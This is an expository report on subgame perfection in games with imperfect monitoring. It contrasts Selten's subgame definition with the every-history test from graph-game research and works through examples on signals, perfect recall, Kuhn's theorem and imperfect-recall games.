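# Subgame-perfect equilibria in games with imperfect monitoring and how they depend on what players can distinguish

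## Histories, information sets and two definitions of subgame perfection

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a collection of plans, one for each player, that is an equilibrium of the whole game and of every part of it that could stand alone as a game. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, in a study of oligopoly, to rule out equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. Economists apply it to bargaining, market entry and repeated dealings. Computer scientists apply it to games on graphs, in which players move a token from vertex to vertex, usually without end. These games model interacting programs and machines.

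Subgame perfection is fairly easy to apply when every player sees every move. It takes more care under imperfect monitoring, where players learn about past moves only through signals that may not reveal them. A player who cannot tell two situations apart has to act the same way in both, so it is not obvious which parts of the game can be treated as separate games. Two definitions of subgame perfection are in use, and they can disagree unless every move is visible.

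### An entry game

An entrant decides whether to enter a market where the incumbent is the only firm. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either fights, which gives each firm −1, or accommodates, which gives each firm 1. Entry games are a standard introduction to the subject, and Rasmusen (2005) also uses one in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*.

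A strategy profile is one complete plan for each player. The entrant has two plans and so does the incumbent, which makes four profiles (the entrant's payoff comes first):

| | Fight if the entrant enters | Accommodate if the entrant enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Enter** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing only her own plan. "Enter, accommodate" is one, because the entrant would drop from 1 to 0 by staying out and the incumbent would drop from 1 to −1 by fighting. "Stay out, fight" is also one. Entering against an incumbent that plans to fight would earn the entrant −1 instead of 0, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans, because the entrant stays out. If the incumbent instead plans to fight with probability *p*, entering earns 1 − 2*p* on average, so staying out is optimal whenever *p* is at least one half, and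 each such *p* gives a Nash equilibrium.

These equilibria depend on a threat to fight that game theorists call non-credible. If the entrant enters anyway, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating, so fighting would be a mistake. Subgame perfection also requires the plans for what happens after entry to form an equilibrium of that situation on its own. Only the incumbent moves there, so it has to accommodate. An entrant that expects this gets 1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters. Subgame perfection therefore keeps "Enter, accommodate" and rules out all the equilibria in which the entrant stays out.

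We could not have learned this from the table alone, because the table would be the same if the incumbent had to choose without seeing whether the entrant had come in. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, made the general point that a table of plans and payoffs is not enough to determine whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect. We also need to know who moves when and what each mover knows.

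### Histories, signals and records

A history is the full record of moves and states up to some point in a game, whether or not any player saw them. Bouyer (2017), in *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring*, sets this out for games that run in rounds. A token sits on a vertex of a graph. Each player privately picks an action. The list of everybody's actions is the move for that round, and the current vertex and the move together determine the next vertex. A history is then a sequence

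*h* = *v*₀ *m*₀ *v*₁ *m*₁ *v*₂ … *m*ₖ₋₁ *v*ₖ

in which *v*₀ is the starting vertex, *m*₀ the first move, *v*₁ the vertex it leads to, and so on. Games in which players take turns fit the same scheme: in each round, all players but one have only a single action available.

After each round, every player receives a signal that depends on the move and the new vertex. The signal may reveal everything, only the new vertex, or almost nothing. Bouyer's motivating example is a wireless network in which each device chooses how strongly to transmit and then learns only the overall load on the network, so it has to guess what any particular neighbour did.

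What a player knows at a given point is her record. In Bouyer's model the record of player *i* holds the starting vertex, her own actions and her signals:

*r*ᵢ(*h*) = *v*₀, (*m*₀(*i*), *s*₁), (*m*₁(*i*), *s*₂), …, (*m*ₖ₋₁(*i*), *s*ₖ)

Here *m*₀(*i*) is player *i*'s own part of the first move and *s*₁ is the signal she receives after it. The record includes other players' actions and the vertices after *v*₀ only so far as the signals reveal them. Two histories *h* and *h*′ are indistinguishable for player *i* if *r*ᵢ(*h*) = *r*ᵢ(*h*′). Many papers on graph games build the record from signals alone (the signals-only convention). Bouyer argues that this is harmless for Nash equilibrium but not for subgame perfection.

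A signal is public if all players receive the same one and private if they may receive different ones. Players can have different information even when the signal is public. In one of Bouyer's examples, three players each choose *a* or *b*, then all see the same colour, yellow or green. Suppose the moves (*a*, *b*, *a*) and (*a*, *a*, *a*) lead to the same colour. Players 1 and 3 cannot tell the two histories apart, since they played *a* in both, but player 2 can because she remembers her own move.

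An information set of player *i* consists of all the histories at which she moves and has a given record. She cannot tell these histories apart, but she can distinguish them from every other history at which she moves. If an information set contains only one history, she knows exactly what has happened when she reaches it.

Economists usually draw the game as a tree, with one branch for each possible action, and mark the information sets on it directly. Northwestern University's *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information* requires that all the points in an information set belong to the same player and that none of them come after another. The same actions must also be available at each point, since otherwise the player could tell the points apart by her options. Information sets based on Bouyer's records always satisfy the condition that no point comes after another, because a record grows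 by one entry every round and so a history can never have the same record as its own continuation.

Information sets are needed even to represent simple simultaneous choice, because one player has to move first in a tree. If two players choose at the same time, player 1 moves first in the tree, and all the histories that follow her choice belong to one information set of player 2. Player 2 therefore moves later in the tree without knowing what player 1 chose.

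### Strategies, perfect recall and Nash equilibrium

A strategy for player *i* assigns an available action to every history at which she moves, and it must assign the same action to *h* and *h*′ if she cannot distinguish them. It therefore picks one action for each information set. For example, suppose player 1 chooses between two options and player 2 then chooses between two replies. If player 2 sees the first choice, she has two information sets and 2 × 2 = 4 strategies, including "copy player 1" and "do the opposite". If she does not see it, she has one information set and two strategies, and "copy player 1" is not one of them.

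Players may also randomise. A behaviour strategy assigns a probability to each action at each information set, and the player randomises separately each time she reaches an information set.

Perfect recall means that a player never forgets what she has seen or done. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) defines it formally using the ordered list of information sets at which player *i* has moved in a history, with the action she took at each. Perfect recall holds if all the histories in any one of her information sets give the same list. Nebel and Mattmüller's lecture slides, *Game Theory*, call this list her experience record and show two small games that violate the condition, one in which the player forgets that she has moved and one in which she forgets which move she made. Records of Bouyer's kind rule out both cases, because two identical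 records match at every entry and the entries include the player's own actions.

For Nash equilibrium, write σ for a strategy profile, σᵢ for player *i*'s part of it and σ₋ᵢ for everybody else's. Let *u*ᵢ(σ | *h*) be the payoff that player *i* can expect, given that play has reached the history *h* and that all players follow σ from there on. Then consider the condition

*u*ᵢ(σ | *h*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ | *h*) for every player *i* and every alternative strategy σᵢ′.

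A Nash equilibrium is a profile that satisfies this condition at the start of the game, when *h* is just *v*₀. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, interprets it as a steady state in which each player knows from long experience how the others behave and, given that knowledge, has no reason to change her own behavior.

Bouyer notes that when nobody randomises, the Nash equilibria are the same whether or not a player's alternative strategies have to respect indistinguishability. A profile without randomness produces a single line of play, which never passes through two indistinguishable histories because the record keeps growing. So whatever a deviating player could gain with a strategy that tells such histories apart, she could also gain with one that doesn't.

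### Selten's subgames and the subgame test

Both definitions of subgame perfection use the inequality above, and differ only in the list of histories at which it has to hold.

On Selten's definition, a subgame is a part of the game that begins at some history and satisfies three conditions. The player who moves at that history knows exactly which history it is, so her information set contains no other. The part includes everything that can follow. If it contains one history of an information set, it contains all the others in that set. The procedure in lecture slides from UC Davis is to start from an information set with one history, take the entire tree from there, and check whether any information set has been split. The whole game always counts as a subgame of itself, and any other subgame is called proper.

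A subgame cannot split an information set, because that would give a player information they lack in the original game. Suppose a player must move without knowing whether play began with "left" or "right". If we treated the part of the tree after "left" as a separate game, that player would know that play had gone left.

The subgame test is Selten's condition that a profile be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, so the inequality must hold at every history that starts a subgame. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibrium* explains how to find such profiles in a finite game. One picks a subgame that contains no smaller subgame, finds a Nash equilibrium of it, replaces the subgame with that equilibrium's payoffs, and repeats this on the remaining game. In the entry game, the only proper subgame begins after entry. The incumbent accommodates there, so one replaces the subgame with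 the payoffs (1, 1), and the entrant then chooses between 0 from staying out and 1 from entering. If a subgame has several Nash equilibria, each may lead to a different solution of the full game.

Selten wanted to exclude profiles that prescribe non-equilibrium behaviour in subgames that play does not reach. By the mid-1970s he had concluded that his definition did not fully solve this problem, because a game can have unreached parts that are not subgames. He called his earlier use of "perfect" premature, renamed the old concept "subgame perfect", and used "perfect" for a stricter one. Every perfect equilibrium in the new sense is subgame perfect, but the converse fails. Sequential equilibrium, a later response to the same problem, adds beliefs at each information set.

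### The every-history test

Work on graph games usually demands equilibrium after every history. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026), in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, define a subgame-perfect equilibrium as a profile whose continuation after each history is a Nash equilibrium of the game that remains. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (2026) has the same definition, and so does Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*. In this literature "subgame" means whatever follows any history, which is broader than Selten's usage. To distinguish the two definitions, this report calls the graph-game condition the every-history test. It requires the inequality to hold at every history, including histories that the players cannot identify.

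Brice's doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2025), gives a small example. Adélaïde and then Barthélémy can each sign a document, and both earn money if and only if both sign. If neither plans to sign, neither can gain by changing plans alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. But it requires Barthélémy to refuse even after Adélaïde has signed, when signing would earn him money. The version in the 2026 paper has three vertices. The first player can stay at vertex *a* for ever or move to *b*. The second can stay at *b* for ever or move to *c*, where both receive 1. "Stay, stay" is a Nash equilibrium, but it fails at the history *ab*, where the second player gains by moving to *c*. It also fails at *aab* and *aaab*, since a history counts whether or not the profile would produce it.

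A game that never ends has infinitely many histories to check. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, when players know all the moves of earlier rounds, it often suffices to check that no player gains by changing one move at one history and then returning to the plan. This works if payoffs are "continuous at infinity", meaning that two plans that agree for long enough yield nearly the same payoffs. It can fail when payoffs depend only on the long run. Brice notes that some graph games have strategy profiles where no player gains by changing finitely many moves after any history, but a player can still gain by deviating infinitely often.

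The two definitions coincide when every player sees everything. Each information set then contains a single history, so no subgame can split an information set, and every history at which somebody moves starts a subgame in Selten's sense. The standard definition for games of perfect information, which *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon* (2025) restates, therefore omits information sets and imposes its condition at every history where the game is not yet over. The two definitions also coincide when players move simultaneously, as long as everybody learns the full move at the end of each round, because a new subgame then begins with each round.

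This explains why the graph-games definition is so short. Bruyère and colleagues, like Brice, study games in which a strategy may depend on the token's entire path. In those games, the every-history test is just a convenient way to write Selten's definition. The choice between the two definitions matters when the short one is applied to a game with signals. Bouyer does this in an appendix, which defines a subgame-perfect equilibrium as a profile that forms a Nash equilibrium after any history, "generated or not by the main profile".

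In general, the every-history test is the stronger of the two. A profile that passes it satisfies the inequality at all histories, including those that start subgames, so it also passes the subgame test. Any profile that passes the subgame test is a Nash equilibrium, because the start of the game is one of the histories that start subgames.

### Hidden matching pennies

Player 1 picks Heads or Tails and keeps the pick hidden. Player 2 then names a side. If the two match, player 2 gets 1 and player 1 gets −1. If they differ, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −1.

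Player 2 has the same record after the histories "player 1 picked Heads" and "player 1 picked Tails", so they form one information set. A behaviour strategy for player 2 is therefore a single number *q*, the probability that she names Heads. Player 1 expects 1 − 2*q* from Heads and 2*q* − 1 from Tails. If *q* is above ½, player 1 does best to pick Tails, but then player 2 would rather name Tails for certain, which contradicts *q* being above ½. The same argument with the sides exchanged rules out *q* below ½, so *q* = ½. By similar reasoning, player 1 also picks each side with probability ½, and both players expect 0. This is the only Nash equilibrium, as Osborne also shows for the version with simultaneous choices.

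The half-and-half profile satisfies the definition based on subgames. A proper subgame would have to start after player 1's pick, but player 2 cannot tell the two histories there apart. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium of it.

By contrast, no profile passes the every-history test. At the history "player 1 picked Heads", player 2 expects 2*q* − 1, which is largest at *q* = 1. At the history "player 1 picked Tails", she expects 1 − 2*q*, which is largest at *q* = 0. The inequality has to hold at both histories, but she must use the same *q* at each. Player 1's strategy makes no difference, because the test covers both histories even if that strategy never reaches one of them.

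Bouyer's remark about deviations helps to explain the problem. From the start of the game, a player gains nothing from being able to tell indistinguishable histories apart. But the every-history test also applies at histories that the player cannot identify, where it compares her strategy with the best she could do from that point on. After Heads, the test compares player 2's strategy with the reply she would choose if she had seen the pick, even though her strategy cannot depend on the pick.

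Suppose that player 2 does see the pick. She then has two information sets instead of one and can plan a separate reply for each. By MIT OpenCourseWare's count, the game has three subgames: the whole game and one after each pick. Under both tests, she matches player 1's pick and gets 1 for certain. Player 1 gets −1 with either pick, so he can choose either one or randomize between them with any probabilities.

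No profile passes the history test in the hidden version, which is a serious problem because the game is very simple, finite and has perfect recall. The subgame test always gives such games a solution, because Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one perfect equilibrium, and every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect. Players may need to randomise, as they do here. The problem also depends on there being a history between the pick and the guess. If both choices belong to a single round of a graph game, no such history exists, and the half-and-half profile passes both tests.

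The subgame test can be too permissive, so the every-history test is not necessarily a mistake. An exercise in the MIT chapter illustrates the problem. Ashok goes to either Wendy's or Pravda, and Beatrice then decides where to go. Ashok prefers Wendy's and Beatrice prefers Pravda. If they end up in the same place, the one who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Otherwise both get 0. When Beatrice sees where Ashok went, her plan to go to Pravda regardless is a non-credible threat. Subgame perfection removes it, so she follows him, and he goes to Wendy's.

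The exercise then changes the game so that Beatrice does not see where Ashok went but can find out at no cost. Consider the profile in which Ashok goes to Pravda and Beatrice goes there too without finding out, although she would have followed him had she looked. The only proper subgames begin after she has looked, and following him is her best response in each. The profile is also a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, since Ashok would get 0 by going to Wendy's. So it passes the subgame test, and Beatrice gets the outcome she prefers by not looking.

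The every-history test does reject this profile. If Ashok has gone to Wendy's, Beatrice gets 0 by going to Pravda and could have had 1. But the test also rejects every other profile, including the one in which she looks and follows him. Her plan must still specify where she would go if she had not looked, and no single choice is best both when Ashok is at Wendy's and when he is at Pravda.

### Games with no proper subgame

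In poker-like games, hidden information can eliminate all proper subgames. In an example from Northwestern University, two players each put in $1 and receive a card, an ace or a king with equal chance, which only they can see. Player 1 folds or raises by $3, and after a raise player 2 folds or calls. Once the cards are dealt, every history shares an information set with another in which the opponent holds the other card, so no proper subgame can begin. The game has one Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 raises with an ace and folds with a king, and player 2 calls with an ace and folds with a king. Player 1 loses 25 cents a hand on average, because she has to fold first when both hold kings. This equilibrium is automatically subgame perfect, since the only subgame is the whole game.

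The same thing happens to the entry game if the incumbent has to set its prices before it learns whether the entrant has come in. "Stay out" and "enter" now leave the incumbent with the same record. The payoffs are unchanged, and the incumbent's choice has no effect if the entrant has stayed out. Entry no longer begins a proper subgame, so "stay out, fight" passes the subgame test. It still fails the every-history test, because the incumbent would do better to accommodate after entry. "Enter, accommodate" passes both. How bad "stay out, fight" is in this version is debatable, since the incumbent never gets to see the entrant arrive and reconsider. The subgame test cannot exclude it, though, because in a game with no proper subgame the inequality has to hold only at the start. There it is the definition of Nash equilibrium, so every Nash equilibrium of such a game is subgame perfect.

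## A player who may not remember her own move

In hidden matching pennies, player 2 cannot tell two histories apart because player 1 conceals his pick. A player can also be unable to distinguish histories that differ only in her own actions. This can happen under the signals-only convention, where a player's record includes the signals she has received but not her own past actions. Bouyer argues against the convention with a small game in which a sensible-looking profile is subgame perfect if players remember their own actions, but is not a strategy profile if they don't.

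### Bouyer's example

Two players each choose *a* or *b* at the starting vertex *v*₀. If player 2 chooses *a*, player 1 wins at once. If player 2 chooses *b*, the token goes to *v*₂ or *v*₃, depending on what player 1 chose, and player 1 then chooses *a* or *b* again, this time alone. Both players receive the same signal at *v*₂ as at *v*₃; call it *s*. Bouyer's figure gives the winners:

| Player 1's first action | Player 2's action | Vertex reached | Player 1's second action | Winner |
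|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | *a* | *v*₁ | none | Player 1 |
| *a* | *b* | *v*₂ | *a* | Player 1 |
| *a* | *b* | *v*₂ | *b* | Player 2 |
| *b* | *b* | *v*₃ | *a* | Player 2 |
| *b* | *b* | *v*₃ | *b* | Player 1 |

So player 1 loses only if player 2 chooses *b* and she then fails to repeat her first action. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

In the profile that Bouyer examines, both players choose *a* at *v*₀, and player 1 plans to choose *a* at *v*₂ and *b* at *v*₃. If records include own actions, player 1's record is *v*₀, (*a*, *s*) at *v*₂ and *v*₀, (*b*, *s*) at *v*₃. She can tell the two vertices apart, although they look alike, because she reaches *v*₂ only if she played *a*. Each history is then alone in its information set and starts a proper subgame. Player 2 cannot tell the histories apart, but he has no choices left to make. Player 1 wins in both subgames if she follows her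 plan. At the start of the game she is already winning, and player 2 cannot gain by switching to *b*, since she would still play *a* at *v*₂ and win. The profile therefore passes both the subgame test and the every-history test.

Under the signals-only convention, player 1's record is *v*₀, *s* at both vertices. The plan gives *a* at one and *b* at the other, so it is not a strategy and there is no profile to test. Bouyer concludes that the convention does not properly model perfect recall. Perfect recall also fails under the formal definition, because the two histories share an information set even though player 1 took different actions to reach them.

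### The same game with signals only

Bouyer's appendix ends with that observation, but it is easy to work out which profiles do pass the two tests under the signals-only convention.

None passes the every-history test. Let *q* be the probability that player 1 chooses *a* after the signal *s*. At *v*₂ she wins with probability *q*, so the test requires *q* = 1, but at *v*₃ she wins with probability 1 − *q*, so it requires *q* = 0. Hidden matching pennies had the same conflict, but there the missing information was about the opponent.

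The two histories now share an information set, so neither starts a subgame, and every Nash equilibrium of the whole game is subgame perfect. In one such equilibrium, player 1 chooses *a* both times, so she wins and player 2 loses whatever he does. Choosing *b* both times works equally well. These are her only equilibrium strategies. If there were any chance that she would not repeat her first action, player 2 would choose *b* for certain, and she could then do better by choosing the same action both times.

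Now suppose that player 1 plans "*a*, then *a*" but chooses *b* by mistake, and player 2 also chooses *b*. The token is at *v*₃, her plan says *a*, and she loses a game that she could have won. If records include own actions, this flaw disqualifies the plan, because *v*₃ starts a subgame. With signals only, the subgame test never looks at *v*₃ separately:

| Player 1's plan (player 2 chooses *a*) | Records include own actions | Signals only |
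|---|---|---|
| *a*, then repeat whatever she chose first | Passes both tests | Not a strategy |
| *a*, then *a* regardless | Nash equilibrium, but fails both tests | Passes the subgame test, fails the every-history test |

Whether the subgame test is too lenient here depends on whether player 1 remembers her first move. Suppose she slips at her first choice with a small probability ε and cannot remember what she did. When she sees *s*, she is at *v*₂ with probability 1 − ε, so *a* wins with probability 1 − ε and *b* with probability ε. Choosing *a* is then the right decision, even though it loses after a slip. If she does remember, choosing *a* at *v*₃ is a blunder. The test gives a reasonable answer for a forgetful player, but the objection is that most models that use the convention are not meant to describe forgetful players.

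### Nash equilibrium when nobody randomises

Bouyer notes that the choice of convention does not affect her results, which concern Nash equilibria without randomness. This is because a plan without randomness already implies which moves the player has made.

Take a plan σ that uses full records and never randomises. A player who has followed it can work out her past actions from her signals alone. The plan gives her first action. That action and the first signal make up her record after one round, and the plan then gives her second action, and so on. One can therefore define a new plan τ that uses only signals:

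τ(*v*₀) = σ(*v*₀)

τ(*v*₀, *s*₁) = σ(*v*₀, (τ(*v*₀), *s*₁))

τ(*v*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂) = σ(*v*₀, (τ(*v*₀), *s*₁), (τ(*v*₀, *s*₁), *s*₂))

and likewise for longer records. Whatever the other players do, σ and τ lead to the same actions. In the other direction, a plan based on signals alone is also a plan on full records, one that ignores part of them. So a player can achieve exactly the same things under either convention, both when she follows a profile and when she deviates from it. The Nash equilibria produce the same lines of play and the same payoffs.

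If we convert player 1's plan from Bouyer's example in this way, "*a*, then repeat" becomes "*a*, then *a*". The instruction to choose *b* at *v*₃ disappears, because a player who follows the plan never gets there. Nash equilibrium doesn't use that instruction, but subgame perfection does, because it also depends on what a player would do after departing from her own plan.

Bouyer says that the convention is also harmless in distributed synthesis, the problem of designing a team of programs that reaches a common goal whatever its environment does. There, too, only the outcomes when the programs follow their instructions from the start matter.

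### A game with no equilibrium

The argument fails when a player randomises as she goes along, because she can then no longer deduce her past moves from her plan. The following game shows how much this can matter.

Player 1 secretly picks Heads or Tails. Player 2 guesses which. Player 1 then picks again, before she learns the guess. She wins if her two picks agree and the guess was wrong. Otherwise player 2 wins.

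If player 1 remembers her first pick, she can choose it by a fair coin toss and then repeat it. Any guess is wrong half the time, so she wins with probability ½. Player 2 can prevent her from doing better by guessing each side with probability ½. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Under the signals-only convention, player 1 knows when she makes her second pick that she has picked before, but not what she picked. A behaviour strategy for her consists of two numbers, the probability *p* that her first pick is Heads and the probability *q* that her second pick is Heads. If player 2 guesses Heads with probability *g*, she wins with probability

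*W* = *pq*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*g*.

The first term covers the case in which she picks Heads twice and player 2 guesses Tails, and the second covers the reverse.

The highest probability of winning that player 1 can guarantee, whatever player 2 guesses, is ¼. If player 2 always guesses Tails, she wins with probability *pq*. If he always guesses Heads, she wins with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The product of these two probabilities is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*). Neither *p*(1 − *p*) nor *q*(1 − *q*) can exceed ¼, so the product is at most 1/16, and the smaller of the two probabilities is at most ¼. She reaches ¼ by setting *p* = *q* = ½, because her picks then agree half the time, and when they agree, the guess is wrong half the time.

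But Player 2 cannot limit her chance of winning to ¼. For any *g* he chooses, she can pick Heads twice and win with probability 1 − *g*, or pick Tails twice and win with probability *g*. At least one of these is ½ or more. His best strategy is to guess each side with probability ½, which limits her chance to ½.

The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, player 1 would have to win with probability at least ½, because otherwise she would switch to picking the same side twice. She would also have to win with probability at most ¼, because otherwise player 2 would switch to the guess that is worse for player 1. Every profile that passes the subgame test or the every-history test is a Nash equilibrium, so no profile passes either test. Selten's existence theorem does not apply, because it assumes perfect recall.

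This is consistent with Bouyer's remark, since she considers only profiles without randomness. The game has no equilibrium of that kind under either convention, because player 2 would guess player 1's first pick if it were certain.

Player 1 does not see the guess before her second pick. If she did, she could secure ½ again, even if she had forgotten her first pick. She can win only if the guess was wrong, in which case her first pick was the opposite of the guess. By picking the opposite of the guess, she would therefore repeat her first pick whenever she could still win.

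Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, use a similar game, the forgetful penalty shoot-out. A footballer decides whether to shoot left or right before the whistle, then decides again just before kicking, having forgotten her first decision. The shot works only if the two decisions agree, and the goalkeeper tries to jump to the correct side. With the paper's payoffs, the shooter can guarantee herself no more than 0, while the goalkeeper cannot hold her below 1. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a Nash equilibrium exactly when these two values are equal. In the guessing game they are ¼ and ½, so neither game has a Nash equilibrium.

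### Kuhn's theorem

Player 1 could avoid the problem by tossing a coin before the game begins. She follows the plan "Heads, Heads" if it lands heads and "Tails, Tails" if it lands tails. Each plan uses only signals, and choosing between them this way wins with probability ½ against any guess. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, in which the player draws one complete plan at random before play and follows it, instead of randomising during play.

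In most of game theory, it makes no difference whether players use mixed or behaviour strategies, because of a theorem Harold Kuhn published in 1953. He proved that if a game has perfect recall, for every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that gives each outcome the same probability whatever the other players do, and vice versa. Kuhn described perfect recall as the rules allowing each player "to remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices".

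To convert a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy, we consider, at each of the player's information sets, only the plans in the mixture that agree with what she has done so far. The behaviour strategy assigns each action the share of these plans' total probability that belongs to plans prescribing that action next.

Suppose player 1 tosses a coin to choose between the plans "Heads, Heads" and "Tails, Tails". If she remembers her first pick, she can get the same result by choosing separately at each move. She picks Heads first with probability ½, because each plan has probability ½, and then repeats her first pick, because only one plan agrees with it. If she sees only signals and doesn't remember her first pick, her second pick has a single information set, where she can't tell which plan she has been following. The same calculation then gives Heads probability ½ at the second pick, so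 her two picks are independent and her chance of winning falls from ½ to ¼.

| Player 1 | She can secure | Player 2 can hold her to | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers her first pick | ½ | ½ | Yes |
| Signals only, mixed strategies | ½ | ½ | Yes |
| Signals only, behaviour strategies | ¼ | ½ | No |

Tewolde and colleagues note that mixed strategies restore an equilibrium in the penalty shoot-out, but set them aside because they would imply a form of memory. A player who tosses a coin before the game must still know the result when she makes her second pick, and if she remembers that the coin landed heads, she also knows that her first pick was Heads. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) takes the same view and treats behaviour strategies as the standard choice when recall is imperfect.

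The theorem can also fail in the other direction if a player forgets whether she has moved. The standard example is the absent-minded driver of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997), who passes two identical exits and cannot tell, on reaching one, whether it is the first or the second. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) gives a version in which leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who continues with probability *x* at each exit has an expected payoff of *x*² + 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = ⅔, where it equals 4/3. A mixed strategy can only choose at random between "always exit", worth 0, and "always continue", worth 1, so it never yields more than 1. The signals-only convention cannot produce this kind of forgetting in a game that runs in rounds,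 because the player receives a signal every round and can count how often she has moved.

### Recent work on imperfect recall

Under the signals-only convention, a player forgets her own actions and nothing else. Researchers call this A-loss recall, and *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives a condition for a Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies to exist. The condition uses a second version of the game, which splits the player's information sets just enough to give her perfect recall. The original game has an equilibrium if and only if the second version has one in which she behaves the same way at all the information sets split from the same original set.

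Both games above fit this condition. In Bouyer's game with memory, "*a*, then *a* regardless" is a Nash equilibrium plan that prescribes *a* at both *v*₂ and *v*₃, so an equilibrium survives when she forgets. In the guessing game with memory, player 1 can secure ½ only if she picks each side with equal probability and always repeats her pick. Repeating it requires Heads at one information set and Tails at the other, so no equilibrium survives when she forgets.

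It is hard in general to determine whether an equilibrium exists. Tewolde and colleagues prove that distinguishing games that have a Nash equilibrium from games that lack even an approximate one is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe contains harder problems than NP does. This holds even for two-player games with directly opposed interests in which neither player is absent-minded. If the players have perfect recall, an algorithm can solve such games in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

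The difficulty arises because the formula for *W* multiplies two of player 1's own probabilities. When player 2 guesses at random, "always Heads" and "always Tails" each win with probability ½, but the strategy halfway between them, *p* = *q* = ½, wins with probability only ¼. Her payoff is therefore not concave in her own probabilities, and standard existence proofs rely on concavity. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* treats games with imperfect recall as games with polynomial payoffs and develops ways to certify that a given game is concave. It also proves that checking concavity is computationally hard in general.

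Another response is to ask for less than a Nash equilibrium. In the multiselves approach, which Tewolde and colleagues also analyse, a player at one information set takes her behaviour at all the others as given, as if a different person were acting there. If nobody is absent-minded, a finite game always has an equilibrium of this kind. In the guessing game, one such equilibrium has *p*, *q* and *g* all equal to ½. If either of player 1's picks is random, she gains nothing by changing the other. She would gain by changing both together, from ¼ to ½, but the multiselves approach does not consider such a deviation.

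This describes a team more naturally than it describes one person with a plan. Suppose that two partners who cannot communicate make the two picks. The second never learned what the first picked, so neither has forgotten anything. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) reviews research that uses this equivalence between teams and forgetful players, including an analysis of bidding in bridge. For a team, a mixed strategy means that the partners toss a coin together before they separate, which doubles the payoff they can guarantee in the guessing game.

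### Whether to leave own actions out

The main argument for the signals-only convention is simplicity, since a strategy only has to map sequences of signals to actions. The convention has no drawback for distributed synthesis or for Nash equilibria without randomness.

Defenders of the convention can add that it still allows a modeller to represent a player who remembers. In Bouyer's model, a signal may depend on the entire move, including the player's own action. A modeller who wants player *i* to remember can therefore replace her signal *s* with the pair (*m*(*i*), *s*), where *m*(*i*) is the action she has just taken. Her signals then contain everything a full record would.

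Adding each player's own action to her signal makes a public signal private, because different players then receive different signals. Results that assume a public signal, such as Bouyer's method for computing Nash equilibria, no longer apply as they stand. Announcing everyone's actions to everyone would keep the signal public, but it would change the game. In the guessing game, player 2 would learn the first pick if he had not yet guessed. If each player's own actions go in her record instead of her signal, the signal can stay public and she still knows what she did.

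The stronger objection is that the convention introduces forgetting that the modeller may not have intended. In Bouyer's game it rules out the obvious plan of repeating one's first action. In the guessing game it removes every equilibrium, and a reader who had not noticed the convention might blame the conflict between the players. In repeated games with noisy signals, players can sometimes achieve more by remembering their own actions.

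Some players really do forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that has to judge how skilled the driver is but, for privacy reasons, may not store information about them, and poker programs that deliberately discard unimportant details of the past so that they can represent the present more finely. Anyone modeling such a system should specify what it forgets. The signals-only convention, which leaves out a player's own actions, would be right only if those actions were what the system forgot.

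### Separating what players learn from what they remember

Battigalli and Generoso (2024), in *Information flows and memory in games*, trace the confusion to information sets. They argue that a description of the rules of a game should not depend on who plays it. Economists already separate rules from tastes, since they can describe an auction without saying how much risk the bidders like to take. An information set, however, combines the rules with the player's memory. It shows that she cannot distinguish two histories, but not whether she was never told the difference or has forgotten it.

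Battigalli and Generoso illustrate this with Alice, who leaves home and then cannot remember whether she locked the door. She can go back to check or carry on. In the tree, "locked" and "not locked" form one information set, as they would if someone else had been responsible for locking the door and had not told her whether they did. Battigalli and Generoso also question Kuhn's wording that the rules "allow" a player to remember. Rules can determine what a player is told, but it is unclear how they could stop her from remembering what she did.

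Their alternative describes the rules of the game and the players' memory separately. The rules specify which messages each player receives during the game, and a player's actions and messages together form her personal history, which is essentially Bouyer's record. The description of memory lists, for each personal history, the personal histories that the player cannot rule out afterwards. With perfect memory, the list contains only the true one. A player with bounded memory remembers only the most recent items. A player with what Battigalli and Generoso call statistical memory knows how often each thing happened but not in what order. They also describe a player who remembers all her actions but none of her messages, which is the opposite of the signals-only convention, where she remembers only her messages.

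They prove that if players have perfect memory, their information sets satisfy perfect recall, whatever messages the rules provide. So in Bouyer's game, no rule about messages could by itself put *v*₂ and *v*₃ into one information set of player 1. She must also have forgotten her first action, which is part of her personal history. Conversely, every system of information sets, including those that violate perfect recall, can arise from some combination of messages and memory, and usually from several.

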